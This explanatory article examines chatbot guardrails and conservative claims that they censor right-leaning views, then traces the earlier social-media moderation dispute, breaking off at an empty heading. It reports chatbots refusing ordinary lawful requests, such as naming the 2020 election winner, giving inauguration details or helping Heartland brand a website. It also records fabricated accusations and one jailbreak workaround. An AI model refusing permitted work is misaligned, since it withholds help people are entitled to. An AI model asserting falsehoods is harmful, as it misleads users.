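# Chatbot Guardrails and the Claim That They Censor Conservative Views

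## What is a chatbot guardrail, and when is a refusal called censorship?

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. All run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. A model with no further training will produce abuse or bomb-making advice about as readily as harmless text, so developers add restrictions. A guardrail is any measure, inside or around a chatbot, meant to stop it from producing certain content. A refusal is a response that declines the task, openly or by changing the subject.

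Since 2023, some American conservatives have said that these guardrails suppress right-leaning speech, a complaint they had earlier made against social media companies. The complaint raises three questions that need different evidence: whether chatbots refuse right-leaning requests more often than left-leaning ones, whether they refuse conservative users more often than liberal users, and whether their answers lean left. All three depend on where refusals come from and what counts as a refusal.

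### The layers of a guardrail

A request can run into a guardrail at four places: in the model itself, in a separate filter, in the operator's standing instructions, and in a rule about what the product is for. One short question, "Who won the 2020 presidential election?", caused trouble for several products in the autumn of 2026 and is a convenient one to follow through all four. (Joe Biden won it, by 306 electoral votes to Donald Trump's 232.)

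Developers also train the model itself to refuse. After the initial training on text, they show it examples of good responses, then score its own attempts and train it towards the ones that score well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. Its older models learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, and small changes in wording could change the result. The model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a fireworks compound at a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a blunter prompt asked for the same details. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the output instead. Each attempt receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A dangerous answer therefore gets no reward however useful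 it is, and a curt refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and omits the risky detail, and a refusal that points to an alternative.

Written policy guides the scoring. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, tells them to follow instructions except in specific categories that require refusal or safe completion (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented an earlier version as covering every reason the company intends its models to refuse. Naming the winner of an election harms nobody, so under this policy a chatbot should say plainly who won in 2020. It may not do so every time, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and a politically charged question can fall close to the model's learned boundary between answering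 and refusing.

Another kind of guardrail, a separate classifier, scores the user's message or the model's draft reply for categories of harm and blocks whatever crosses a threshold. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for companies that build on Gemini, describes such filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, and says that a filter that blocks a reply empties the reply field and sends the model no feedback. The current adjustable categories in Google's *Safety settings* are harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters, all switched off by default for recent models. An earlier version also included "civic integrity", which covered election-related queries, but Google's code reference now marks that category as deprecated. A business that had switched it on could have blocked the 2020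 question regardless of how the model would have answered.

Filters of this kind seem to account for few refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. A filter blocked 2% of the requests, and the model itself replied without doing the task in 77%. But the prompts concerned topics such as violence and sex crimes, so the proportions for political requests could be quite different.

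The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer or operator that a chatbot reads before the user's message. A single sentence in it can rule out a whole subject, an operator can change it without retraining the model, and users usually cannot see it. Researchers also have trouble seeing it. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a 2024 classification of refusals, has a category for refusals caused by system messages but includes few examples, because most public datasets leave those messages out.

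Without seeing its configuration, nobody could tell why America.gov, a federal government chatbot that runs on Gemini and Grok, refused to tell a reporter who won the 2020 election. On September 29, 2026, it named Biden as the winner. The next morning it told the reporter that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results", while her colleagues elsewhere in the country still got Biden. By that afternoon she was getting Biden again. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) asked specialists what had happened, and they offered several explanations: the system prompt, chance, a difference between the two underlying models, or stored answers, which the site may reuse for up to two hours. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, added that the guardrails could also be steering the output towards what the president or his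 party wants.

Finally, a company may bar a product from handling a subject at all. Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict Gemini's responses to election-related queries, and in 2024 it extended the restrictions to several other AI products, including the AI summaries in its search engine. The restrictions were broad enough that when Fox News Digital asked about the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024, Gemini replied that it could not help with "elections and political figures right now", as Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* reported. Google has since reversed course, and Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, announced that Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine, would supply polling places and live results. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards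 in 2026* (2026) likewise promises voting information and live vote counts in ChatGPT, but keeps a ban on using its products for mass campaign messaging for or against a candidate.

Even so, in the last week of October 2026, Google's AI Mode would not name the winner of the 2020 election and sent users to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission. Google's Gemini app answered correctly on the same day, as Katz (2026) found in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*. AI Mode also named the winner for testers who connected through France or Canada, according to Molloy (2026) in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*. Google said its systems check answers about recent elections against news or Associated Press data and answers about older ones against historical records, and that neither check covered 2020. It fixed the problem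 within about a day, but Molloy objected that nobody outside Google can check that explanation. A claim that "Gemini refuses" a question must therefore specify the product, country and date to be testable.

### From refusal to hedging

Many refusals are less explicit than "I can't help with that". A chatbot may instead answer a related question, lecture the user, or provide only part of what the user wanted. A chatbot that does the whole task but adds caveats or opposing arguments the user did not ask for is hedging. Hedging does not count as a refusal here, although a user who wanted a campaign speech without caveats may not care about the difference.

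The measured refusal rate can depend heavily on what a researcher counts as a refusal. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) labelled 1,706 ChatGPT responses by hand, expecting them to fall into two groups, but found a continuum. ChatGPT rejected the request outright in 346 responses, or 20%. Another 215 responses answered a related but more acceptable question, and 3 urged the user to consider ethics or safety. Including these raises the rate to 33%. Reuter and Schulze also counted 21 answers that came with a disavowal and 61 that contradicted something the question assumed, which brings the total to 646, or 38%. The last group is the most doubtful, because telling a user that a premise is false may be the best answer available.

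Measured refusal rates depend as much on the counting method as on the definition of refusal. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) counted refusals in the same responses from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in two ways. One method searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The other used a model judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's responses, and also caught polite changes of subject. When a simulated user began with a short self-introduction, the stock phrases became rarer but the overall refusal rate did not fall, because the model declined in a more conversational way. A study that relied on keywords would have reported a difference in refusal when the difference was mostly in phrasing.

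Models also sometimes refuse in the first line and then supply the requested text, or agree and then don't supply it. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore classify a response by what it delivers, as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance.

The number of refusals counted also depends on how many times the chatbot is asked. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025 and repeated the demand for an answer up to five times. Most chatbots answered after being pressed once or twice. Gemini consistently refused, and Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered but always added context about the state of the debate. Several of these chatbots would look much more restrictive if scored on their first reply alone than they do after the third.

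Hedging complicates the claim that chatbots censor conservative views. Suppose a chatbot writes a speech for a tax cut and adds three objections, then writes a speech against the cut and adds none. It refused neither request, so a count of refusals would miss that the user who wanted the first speech got worse service.

### Differential refusal, slant and factual error

Differential refusal means refusing requests or users from one political side more often than comparable ones from the other. An example would be a chatbot that drafts a petition for stricter gun laws but declines to draft one for looser laws. Reuter and Schulze recorded a similar, though nonpartisan, case in which ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about women but told one about men.

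Single anecdotes usually lack this essential comparison. In January 2025, Gemini declined to give the time and place of Trump's inauguration. NewsBusters' *Google AI Undermines Trump’s Inauguration in Latest Act of Defiance* (2025), from the conservative Media Research Center, described this as defiance of the president. ChatGPT and Grok answered the same questions, so Gemini's rule was stricter than theirs. Showing that it was stricter towards Republicans would require asking Gemini the same sort of question about a Democrat.

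In the AI Mode episode, the writer Charles C. Mann asked who won the 2020 election and, a minute apart, who won in 2024. He got a deflection about Biden's victory and a direct answer about Trump's. This raised suspicion of bias toward conservatives rather than against them. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reported that a *Philadelphia Inquirer* writer asked whether Google was trying to win a Republican primary. Google replied that the same gap affected the 2022 Senate races. If Google is right, the unequal treatment was real but unintended, which is why a measured difference in refusals cannot by itself establish a motive.

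Slant is a lean towards one political side in the content of an answer, and it can occur without any refusal. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and its answer was "misinformation and disinformation." Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, called the answer idiotic and promised a fix. The version released the next day gave low birth rates instead, according to Brookings. Both answers complied fully with the request, but many readers would place them on different sides of American politics.

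A factual error is a false statement, and it may favour nobody. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. An old registration deadline, for example, misleads voters of either party. Headline figures sometimes combine factual errors with other faults. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the company Forum AI found four leading chatbots' answers about elections failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. The article also reported that nearly 36% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The 90% figure cannot be used to measure political bias, because an answer could fail for a poor choice of source alone.

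### Three senses of "censorship"

In the narrowest sense, censorship is a law or government order that forbids or punishes speech. A statute that barred chatbots from producing arguments against a government policy would qualify. The First Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits almost all such censorship when the government singles out a viewpoint, with exceptions for narrow categories such as incitement and true threats.

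The word "censorship" also covers state pressure on private companies. When officials informally press a company to change what speech it carries or produces, the practice is called jawboning. Officials may criticize a company and try to persuade it, but they may not coerce it into suppressing speech on their behalf. The Supreme Court unanimously restated this rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator and the insurers she oversaw. Hard cases depend on whether a remark amounted to a threat and whether the company would have acted the same way without it. Officials of either party can be accused of jawboning. Brookings describes the Trump administration as pressing AI companies to move their products towards conservative beliefs in the name of neutrality.

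Most complaints about chatbots concern a private company's own choice. The First Amendment restrains government, so a user whose request ChatGPT refuses has no claim under it against OpenAI. It may even protect the company, since the Supreme Court has treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. It is less clear how far that reasoning extends to text that a model generates. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against Character.AI, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. America.gov is unusual because its operator is the government, which has wide freedom to decide what it will say in its own name.

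Critics still use the word "censorship" for companies' private choices, and so do others. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologized for "too much censorship" on his own platforms. Li, Chen and Saphra call material that OpenAI's terms of service prohibit "censored information", and Reuter and Schulze filed their paper under the subject heading "Censorship". In everyday English, a censor need not be an official. Another argument for the word is scale. Reuter and Schulze warned in 2023 that ChatGPT might soon mediate the flow of information to a large part of humanity. When a handful of companies play that role, the absence of a law requiring a refusal is little help to a user who gets the same one everywhere. Some critics also suspect that what looks like a company's own choice began as a request from officials, which would make it jawboning.

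The tone of a refusal may contribute to the perception of censorship. In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, models gave ethical reasons for 70% of their refusals and cited the company's rules for only 6%. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by models from early 2024 but had almost vanished two years later. The prompts were harmful, and the researchers did not survey users. Still, someone who makes a lawful political request and is told it is wrong, rather than just against the service's rules, has some reason to feel judged.

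In one respect, "censorship" describes a chatbot's refusal less well than it describes a moderator's deletion of a post, which removes something a person has already said. When a chatbot declines to draft a speech, the user can still write it. The user loses help or information, and how much that matters depends on how easily they can get it elsewhere.

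## What do conservative critics say chatbots do?

Conservative critics say a few technology companies have built their own politics into products that many people treat as neutral. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, names President Trump as one of these critics. The Missouri Attorney General's Office has made the same charge, complaining that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI ranked Trump last despite his "clear record of pro-Israel policies".

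Wynton Hall gives one of the fullest versions of the argument in his 2026 book *Code Red*, which he discussed with Fox News that March. He first points to the politics of the people who build chatbots. By his figures, 85% of political donations from employees of Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple go to Democrats. He argues that these companies train their models heavily on outlets such as the *New York Times*, *The Atlantic* and Reuters and largely leave out conservative ones. He says the models then repeat those outlets' outlook as if it were objective truth, and users trust the answers too much because a machine seems neutral.

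Critics say guardrails turn this outlook into a restriction. Michael Morris, who directs the Media Research Center's project on technology companies, said that Americans were again seeing a tech giant "sell censorship in the name of safety" (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). He compared it to what social media companies did during the COVID-19 pandemic. His colleague Catherine Salgado wrote for MRC Free Speech America in December 2025 that tech companies had dropped many older forms of censorship and now silenced the right through AI and news aggregators. In *Claude shows the future*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Kendal (2026) argues that if AI will define the future economy, as its makers insist, a company that withholds it from people with the wrong views shuts them out of much more than conversations with a chatbot.

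Elon Musk has made the complaint for longer than most. He calls the problem the "woke mind virus", and he has a commercial interest in the charge because he started xAI partly to build an "anti-woke" rival. The MRC's criticism is harder to dismiss as commercially motivated, since it also criticizes Musk's chatbot, Grok, which NewsBusters called the "Democrats' Online Election Day Campaigner" in an autumn 2025 headline. But the MRC is an advocacy group whose stated mission is to combat falsehoods and censorship by the media and Big Tech, and it chooses its questions to suit that mission.

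Some of the complaints come from ordinary users. Malia Marks, a doctoral student at Cambridge, asked ChatGPT where to submit a column accusing the journal *Nature* of publishing a study that misrepresented its results to disparage conservatives. All the mainstream outlets it suggested leaned left. Fox News reported in May 2026 that when she asked about the *New York Post*, ChatGPT told her the piece would fit well there but that publishing it could damage her credibility and make it harder to place work elsewhere. Her complaint is about this advice, since ChatGPT did not refuse any of her requests. Many of the other complaints are also about something other than a refusal.

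### One-sided refusals, 2023 and 2024

In early 2023, users found that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. Immanuel Can's philosophy forum post *Trusting ChatGPT* describes the psychologist Jordan Peterson getting this result when he changed only the name in his command. The account is second-hand and mentions one plain request for each poem, after which Peterson retried the Trump poem with a workaround that told ChatGPT to imagine it was another computer. Unlike most later episodes, though, this one compares two nearly identical requests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that ChatGPT had shortcomings around bias and said the company was working on them. If the contrast held up over repeated attempts, it was differential refusal, probably because the model's training to avoid partisan content was applied to one politician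 and not the other.

The next big controversy came in February 2024, when Google's new image generator in Gemini seemed reluctant to show white people, even when users asked for Vikings, British kings or Nazi soldiers. It also produced black Founding Fathers and female popes. Many conservatives saw a political agenda. Google called the results a mistake and switched the feature off, and it was still off more than five weeks later. Brookings suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias when it trained the model. If so, a safeguard caused the problem, but it wasn't a rule against conservative speech. Gemini mostly drew what users asked for, but with people of the wrong race or sex.

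Gemini was unusually cautious for some time afterwards. That spring, Zeff and Germain asked five chatbots 20 controversial questions for *We Tested AI Censorship*, an article on the technology site Gizmodo. Gemini declined to answer 10, while Grok answered all 20. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI each declined the same three, which asked for the most popular porn sites, how to hotwire a car and how to extract the drug DMT.

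Gemini's refusals show no clear partisan pattern. It would not answer whether undocumented immigrants help America's GDP or whether Trump is a fascist, and it referred a user who asked "Where is Gaza" to Google Search. A progressive user could have complained about all three. The test also had no matched questions, such as one asking whether a prominent Democrat is a communist, so it cannot show whether Gemini treated the two sides equally. Zeff and Germain did not present it as conclusive. The test is best read as a record of how broadly Google was restricting Gemini in 2024, and the companies have long since replaced the models it covered.

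In September 2024, less than ten weeks before the presidential election, videos spread of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, answering questions about the candidates. When asked why someone should vote for Kamala Harris, Alexa gave a list of reasons. When asked the same about Donald Trump, it replied that it could not promote "a specific political party or a specific candidate". Amazon said this was an error that it had fixed. A guardrail was clearly involved, because Alexa cited the rule in its reply. The rule was neutral as written, but critics could fairly object that it had, in effect, been applied to only one of the two candidates.

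### False answers about conservatives

Other complaints are about chatbots that said untrue things about people on the right. ChatGPT falsely accused Jonathan Turley, a law professor and frequent conservative commentator, of sexual harassment, citing a news article that did not exist and a school where he had never taught. Later, a guardrail stopped it from producing his name at all. Turley wrote that AI had first defamed him and then deleted him, according to an MRC Free Speech America (2025) article on ChatGPT's "suppression of information".

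The model made up the false accusation, as any chatbot can do about anyone. The missing name was the result of a real but crude guardrail. But OpenAI also blocked the names of Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor; Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; and David Mayer, an English professor. Whatever OpenAI's reason for blocking each name, this does not look like a list of conservatives.

The most striking false answers followed the assassination of Charlie Kirk, the founder of the conservative student group Turning Point USA, in September 2025. Chatbots including Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI denied the shooting or named the wrong suspects in the first days, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025). Grok wrote that Kirk was "fine and active as ever", Gulfshore Business reported. It also wrongly identified a 77-year-old retired banker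 living in Toronto as the gunman and described him as a registered Democrat from Utah. So Musk's chatbot made the same kind of mistake as its rivals, and one of its errors cast blame on the left. Blaze Media's *AI chatbots share blame for confusion in wake of Charlie Kirk shooting* offered two likely nonpartisan explanations: the models' information lagged behind events, and they tended to agree with whatever the user seemed to believe.

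Researchers at the MRC asked ChatGPT about Kirk's assassination on four consecutive days in December 2025, and it repeatedly denied that anyone had killed him. The assassination was three months old by then, so breaking news could not explain the errors. MRC Free Speech America treated the denials as evidence of bias, but outdated training data could produce the same answer. A model learns from text collected up to a certain date. If that date was before September 2025, the text would describe Kirk as a living activist, and the model would have no record of his death unless it looked him up.

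One detail in the MRC's report weakens the simplest version of that explanation. In the same period, ChatGPT cited Reuters and Al Jazeera on a recent controversy over US strikes on drug boats, so it was evidently able to search for news. But ChatGPT can search for one question and answer the next from memory, and it is less likely to search when it can already produce an answer. Asking it about other events of the same autumn, including some that embarrassed conservatives, would separate the two explanations. Without that test, the Kirk denials are a serious failure of accuracy with an unproven political cause, and nothing in them suggests that a safety rule was responsible.

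### Labels, opinions and sources

In March 2026, Hall ran his own test. He asked Gemini's "deep research" function, which searches at length and writes a report, to identify senators whose statements had violated Google's hate speech policies. Gemini named several Republicans and no Democrats. It listed Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee for calling transgender identity a harmful cultural influence, and Tom Cotton of Arkansas for cosponsoring a bill to keep transgender students out of certain sports. Fox News reviewed a screen recording. Google replied that Gemini's responses "aren't always perfect" and that surveys placed Gemini among the least biased models.

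The Cotton entry is the most telling because sponsoring a bill is not a statement. Gemini seems to have stretched "hate speech" to cover a policy position that many Republicans hold. It didn't refuse a request here, but a filter that used the same definition would block conservative requests more often. The example doesn't show whether Google's filters work this way, since a chatbot's guess at what a policy forbids is not the policy. Fox News contrasted the list with inflammatory remarks by two Democrats, but neither could have been on it because neither was a senator.

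The MRC ran tests of this kind throughout 2026, usually asking one or more chatbots a single question. In January it asked Claude whether AI "should incorporate the U.S. First Amendment into its policies". Claude answered "not directly", pointing out that the amendment restrains government and that AI serves people in many countries. When pressed, it said there was "a lot to recommend in First Amendment values", including tolerance for offensive speech. MRC Free Speech America saw the exchange as a risk to free speech, though the question was debatable and Claude gave its opinion in full.

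In February the MRC asked chatbots, with no context, "When did he lie to the media?" Gemini and Meta AI both answered as though "he" were Trump, according to MRC Free Speech America. The answers show that the models associate the question with Trump, which may reflect how much has been written about him and the press as well as any hostility to him. Asking a similar question that invited praise would have helped to tell the two apart.

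The later tests had a similar form:

- In August, Pariseau (2026), in *Call 911?*, reported that the AI summaries in Google's search engine had suggested calling emergency services as a remedy for being alone with a Christian or a white person.
- In September, the MRC reported that ChatGPT had called Trump the greatest threat to democracy since Hitler, a finding that Lord (2026), in *AI, ChatGPT, And Its Anti-Trump Propaganda*, took up as proof of propaganda.
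- In October, Ruiz (2026), in *Leftist AI Models Refuse to Endorse Free Speech Week for Americans*, found that ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI said Americans should celebrate Free Speech Week, while Claude and Gemini would say neither yes nor no.
- On November 3, election day, Ruiz, in *ChatGPT Is ONLY Top AI Model to Say 'No' to Photo ID*, asked six chatbots whether people should have to show photo identification to vote. Only ChatGPT said no.
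- Later that month Claude would not say which was dirtier, a Democrat endorsing a Republican or Democrats reportedly recruiting a candidate who shared a Republican senator's name, according to Ruiz, in *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska's Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO*.

The MRC faults some of these chatbots for giving an opinion and others for withholding one. A guardrail that kept ChatGPT from taking a position on voter identification would produce more of the evasions that the MRC objects to in Claude. The two evasive answers may well come from guardrails, since developers train models to be reticent about partisan questions. But neither test included an equivalent question from the other side, so neither shows that the reticence is one-sided. The voter identification result shows, at most, slant in one of the six products.

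Complaints about sources have even less to do with guardrails. In April the MRC announced that Gemini had "divulged" that it judges the reliability of news outlets by relying on the ratings firm Ad Fontes, fact-checkers and Wikipedia, all of which the MRC considers hostile to the right. MRC Free Speech America concluded that Gemini effectively blocks right-leaning media. This evidence is weak because it comes from Gemini's description of itself. A model has no dependable access to how its developers trained it or how its search tool ranks pages, so its account can be plausible but false.

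In May, Fox News asked chatbots for the latest major developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. It had just reported on crude and offensive Reddit posts he had written. Gemini listed four favourable developments and then mentioned "scrutiny" of his "past online footprint". ChatGPT mentioned the posts but framed them as material for Republican attacks. Claude noted that Platner had once written that he had "become a communist" and cited an older Fox News article, but left out the new report, which only Grok credited. Google said Gemini was designed not to favour any ideology or candidate, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

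This is a reasonable test of whether a reader would learn about a scandal from a chatbot, and it found that the reader would learn only part of it. But Fox News was measuring whether chatbots left out its own days-old story, and it did not ask the same question about a Republican with a comparable scandal. Chatbots' citations depend on search rankings, paywalls and which publishers let AI companies use their work. These factors can disadvantage conservative outlets even without any rule about what a chatbot may say.

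### Denial of service

In June 2026, the Heartland Institute, an Illinois think tank known for disputing mainstream climate science, accused Anthropic's chatbot of turning away an entire organization. In a press release reproduced by Targeted News Service, the institute announced that the model "Refuses Service to 'Climate Deniers'". Kendal's column the same day was headlined "No AI for dissenters".

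Claude declined only one request from Heartland, for help with a website's branding. "I'm not going to be able to help with this one," it wrote, and it offered to reconsider. Anthropic did not close an account or bar Heartland from using Claude. The company does not appear to have commented publicly, so there is no company explanation to compare with Heartland's.

Other users with similar views have had no such trouble. In an essay on the website of the climate scientist Judith Curry, Nalven (2026) describes giving Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini four documents that challenge the mainstream view of climate change. All three wrote sceptical analyses, although Nalven was open about the sources reflecting his own position. This makes a general rule against climate sceptics unlikely. However, the tasks were different, and a model might agree to analyse documents for a reader but refuse to help an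 organization promote itself.

This episode fits the complaint better than any other since 2024. Claude flatly refused a lawful request, and Heartland says it did so because of the group's views. Heartland has a real grievance if Claude would have branded a website for a climate campaign group, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

A much larger row about Anthropic's guardrails broke out the same month, and critics often mention the two together. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said on the *All-In* podcast that powerful companies were "going to decide whether you're worthy" of their best AI and would censor what you receive based on how they profile you, which he called "very Orwellian". He was talking about Claude Fable 5, a new model with filters that detected certain requests and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Users complained that this happened when they asked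 about mitochondria or a study linking weight-loss drugs to a lower risk of breast cancer. At first, users were not told about some of the downgrades, but Anthropic promised to tell them after a backlash, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

These guardrails caught harmless questions, but Anthropic said they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). Politics was not on the list. The episode supports Sacks's point that a private company can quietly restrict access to a valuable tool, but it doesn't show whether conservatives get less access than others.

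### What one screenshot can show

A genuine screenshot proves that a chatbot gave a particular answer at least once. That can embarrass a company that says such an answer is impossible, and Amazon changed Alexa after a few videos. But a screenshot can't show how often the answer occurs, because chatbots' replies vary randomly. Brookings asked every question three times in its 2025 tests for this reason. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, changed its answer on 42.5% of the 80 questions.

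Random variation alone can produce what looks like a double standard. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of requests for poems about politicians, regardless of party. A user who asks once for a Trump poem and once for a Biden poem has a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) of seeing the first refused and the second written. If a thousand people try it, about 160 will get that result and about 160 will get the reverse. Both groups will have authentic screenshots, and which ones go viral will depend on who is looking and what their followers want to see.

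The MRC's four days of questions about Kirk are better evidence than one day would have been. If ChatGPT had been denying the assassination only half the time, the chance of four denials in a row would have been about one in sixteen. The repeated denials make a persistent error more likely, but they don't show what caused it.

Critics also rarely say how many answers they discarded. For NewsBusters' *Exposing Gemini*, MRC researchers questioned Gemini from March to July 2024 and published 10 responses, including a refusal to say that Americans should celebrate the Fourth of July. Ten bad answers would be far more damning out of twelve than out of several thousand.

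The wording of the question matters too. The Washington Free Beacon asked chatbots to name a "recent assassination in the U.S. motivated by right-wing ideology", and several named Kirk's. The evidence points the other way, since the accused killer had written of Kirk as a fascist, and a good answer would have said so. But the prompt specified a right-wing killing, and the chatbots supplied the most famous recent killing they could find. Also asking for one "motivated by left-wing ideology" would have shown whether they consistently classified Kirk's killing as right-wing or just followed the user's wording.

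People on the other side collect anecdotes too. That Privacy Guy's *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world* (2026) describes a blogger asking Gemini in June 2026 which person was the biggest threat to world peace. Gemini first gave a measured answer about great-power rivalry. The blogger pressed it until it named someone, and concluded that Google's guardrails were there to protect Trump.

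## How does the complaint relate to the dispute over social media moderation?

Conservatives first made this complaint about content moderation, in which platforms remove, label or demote users' posts. From 2016 they accused Facebook, Twitter and Google of using it against the right. The dispute led to congressional hearings, state laws, two Supreme Court rulings and considerable research. Many of the same people now make the complaint about chatbots, often in the same words.

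### From Trending Topics to the Twitter Files

Accounts of the dispute usually begin with Trending Topics, a list of popular articles that contract staff curated for Facebook. In May 2016 Gizmodo, the site that later put controversial questions to five chatbots, reported that two anonymous former contractors said the team had routinely removed articles from right-wing sources. Other former staff denied this. *False Accusation* (Barrett and Sims, 2021) recounts that Facebook investigated and found no concerted effort against conservatives, but could not rule out "isolated improper actions or unintentional bias". Facebook fired the team anyway and eventually closed the feature.

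Two years later the phrase "shadow banning" entered political debate. A platform shadow bans a user when it hides or demotes their posts without telling them. In July 2018 *Vice* reported that Twitter's search box had stopped suggesting some prominent Republicans when people began typing their names. Twitter blamed a fault that affected about 600,000 accounts, including those of some Democrats, and fixed it within a day. The company had been trying to demote abusive accounts, and its search system also demoted the Republicans because many of those accounts had interacted with them. If that explanation is right, nobody at Twitter set out to hide Republicans.

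The critics' strongest example is the Hunter Biden laptop story. In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails that it said came from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Facebook reduced the story's distribution, and Twitter blocked users from sharing it. Twitter first cited its rule against hacked material, then narrowed that rule under criticism, then said the problem was personal information in the article. Barrett and Sims call the episode "reasonable decisions wrapped in mystifying processes". Jonathan Turley, the law professor whom ChatGPT later falsely accused of harassment, objected in *The NYU Study* (2021) that the *Post* had said all along that the material came from an abandoned laptop, and that newspapers regularly publish leaks from insiders. Events have favoured his side. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey,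 apologized for the block, and in 2022 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* authenticated some of the emails.

On January 8, 2021, two days after his supporters stormed the Capitol, Twitter permanently banned Trump, who had more than 88 million followers. Facebook suspended him indefinitely. Many conservatives saw this as proof that a few executives could silence a sitting president. Barrett and Sims answer that he had broken the platforms' rules for years and that they had indulged him. In 2016, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with employees that Trump's call to bar Muslims from entering the country was hate speech, but left it up because a presidential candidate had said it.

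Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, restored Trump's account, and gave a group of writers access to internal records. Their articles, the Twitter Files, showed staff arguing over how to justify blocking the laptop story. They also showed that Twitter had put hidden labels such as "Trends Blacklist" and "Do Not Amplify" on some accounts, including those of Charlie Kirk and Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed pandemic lockdowns. This was evidence that Twitter had demoted accounts without telling their owners. But the writers gave examples, with no count of how many left-leaning accounts had the same labels. One of them, Matt Taibbi, reported that Twitter had honoured requests from both the Trump White House and the Biden campaign.

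### The courts and the retreat

By early 2021, users had brought about three dozen cases against the platforms over action taken on their accounts or posts, and every one had failed before trial, according to a count by the law professor Eric Goldman that Barrett and Sims cite. The First Amendment does not bind private companies, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from most liability for what users post and for what the platforms take down.

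Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to limit how social media platforms moderate content. Florida threatened fines of up to $250,000 a day for platforms that banned candidates for statewide office, and Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full range of services the laws covered. The majority still explained that a platform engages in expression when it chooses and arranges posts for a feed, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve its preferred political balance.

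In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same summer, Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals accused the Biden administration of pressuring platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing because they had not shown a sufficient link between the officials' conduct and an injury of their own. Platforms had also been removing such posts under their own policies. The Court did not decide whether the administration had acted lawfully or censored anyone, though people on both sides often describe the ruling as if it had. Two months later Zuckerberg wrote to Congress that senior officials had repeatedly pressed Meta, which owns Facebook, over COVID-19 posts, and that he regretted not objecting more openly.

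The companies then made many of the changes that critics had failed to win in court. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on immigration and gender and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, whose fact-checkers Zuckerberg called too politically biased. Twitter, which Musk had renamed X, had already restored right-wing activists banned under its previous management, and YouTube had stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* attributes these changes to conservative pressure.

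The campaign continued after the victory. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order against federal involvement in censorship. A month later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked the public for examples of platforms restricting people because of their speech or affiliations. In August 2026, the FTC was reportedly considering a lawsuit against YouTube over videos the company had removed, according to MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026).

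### What the public believes

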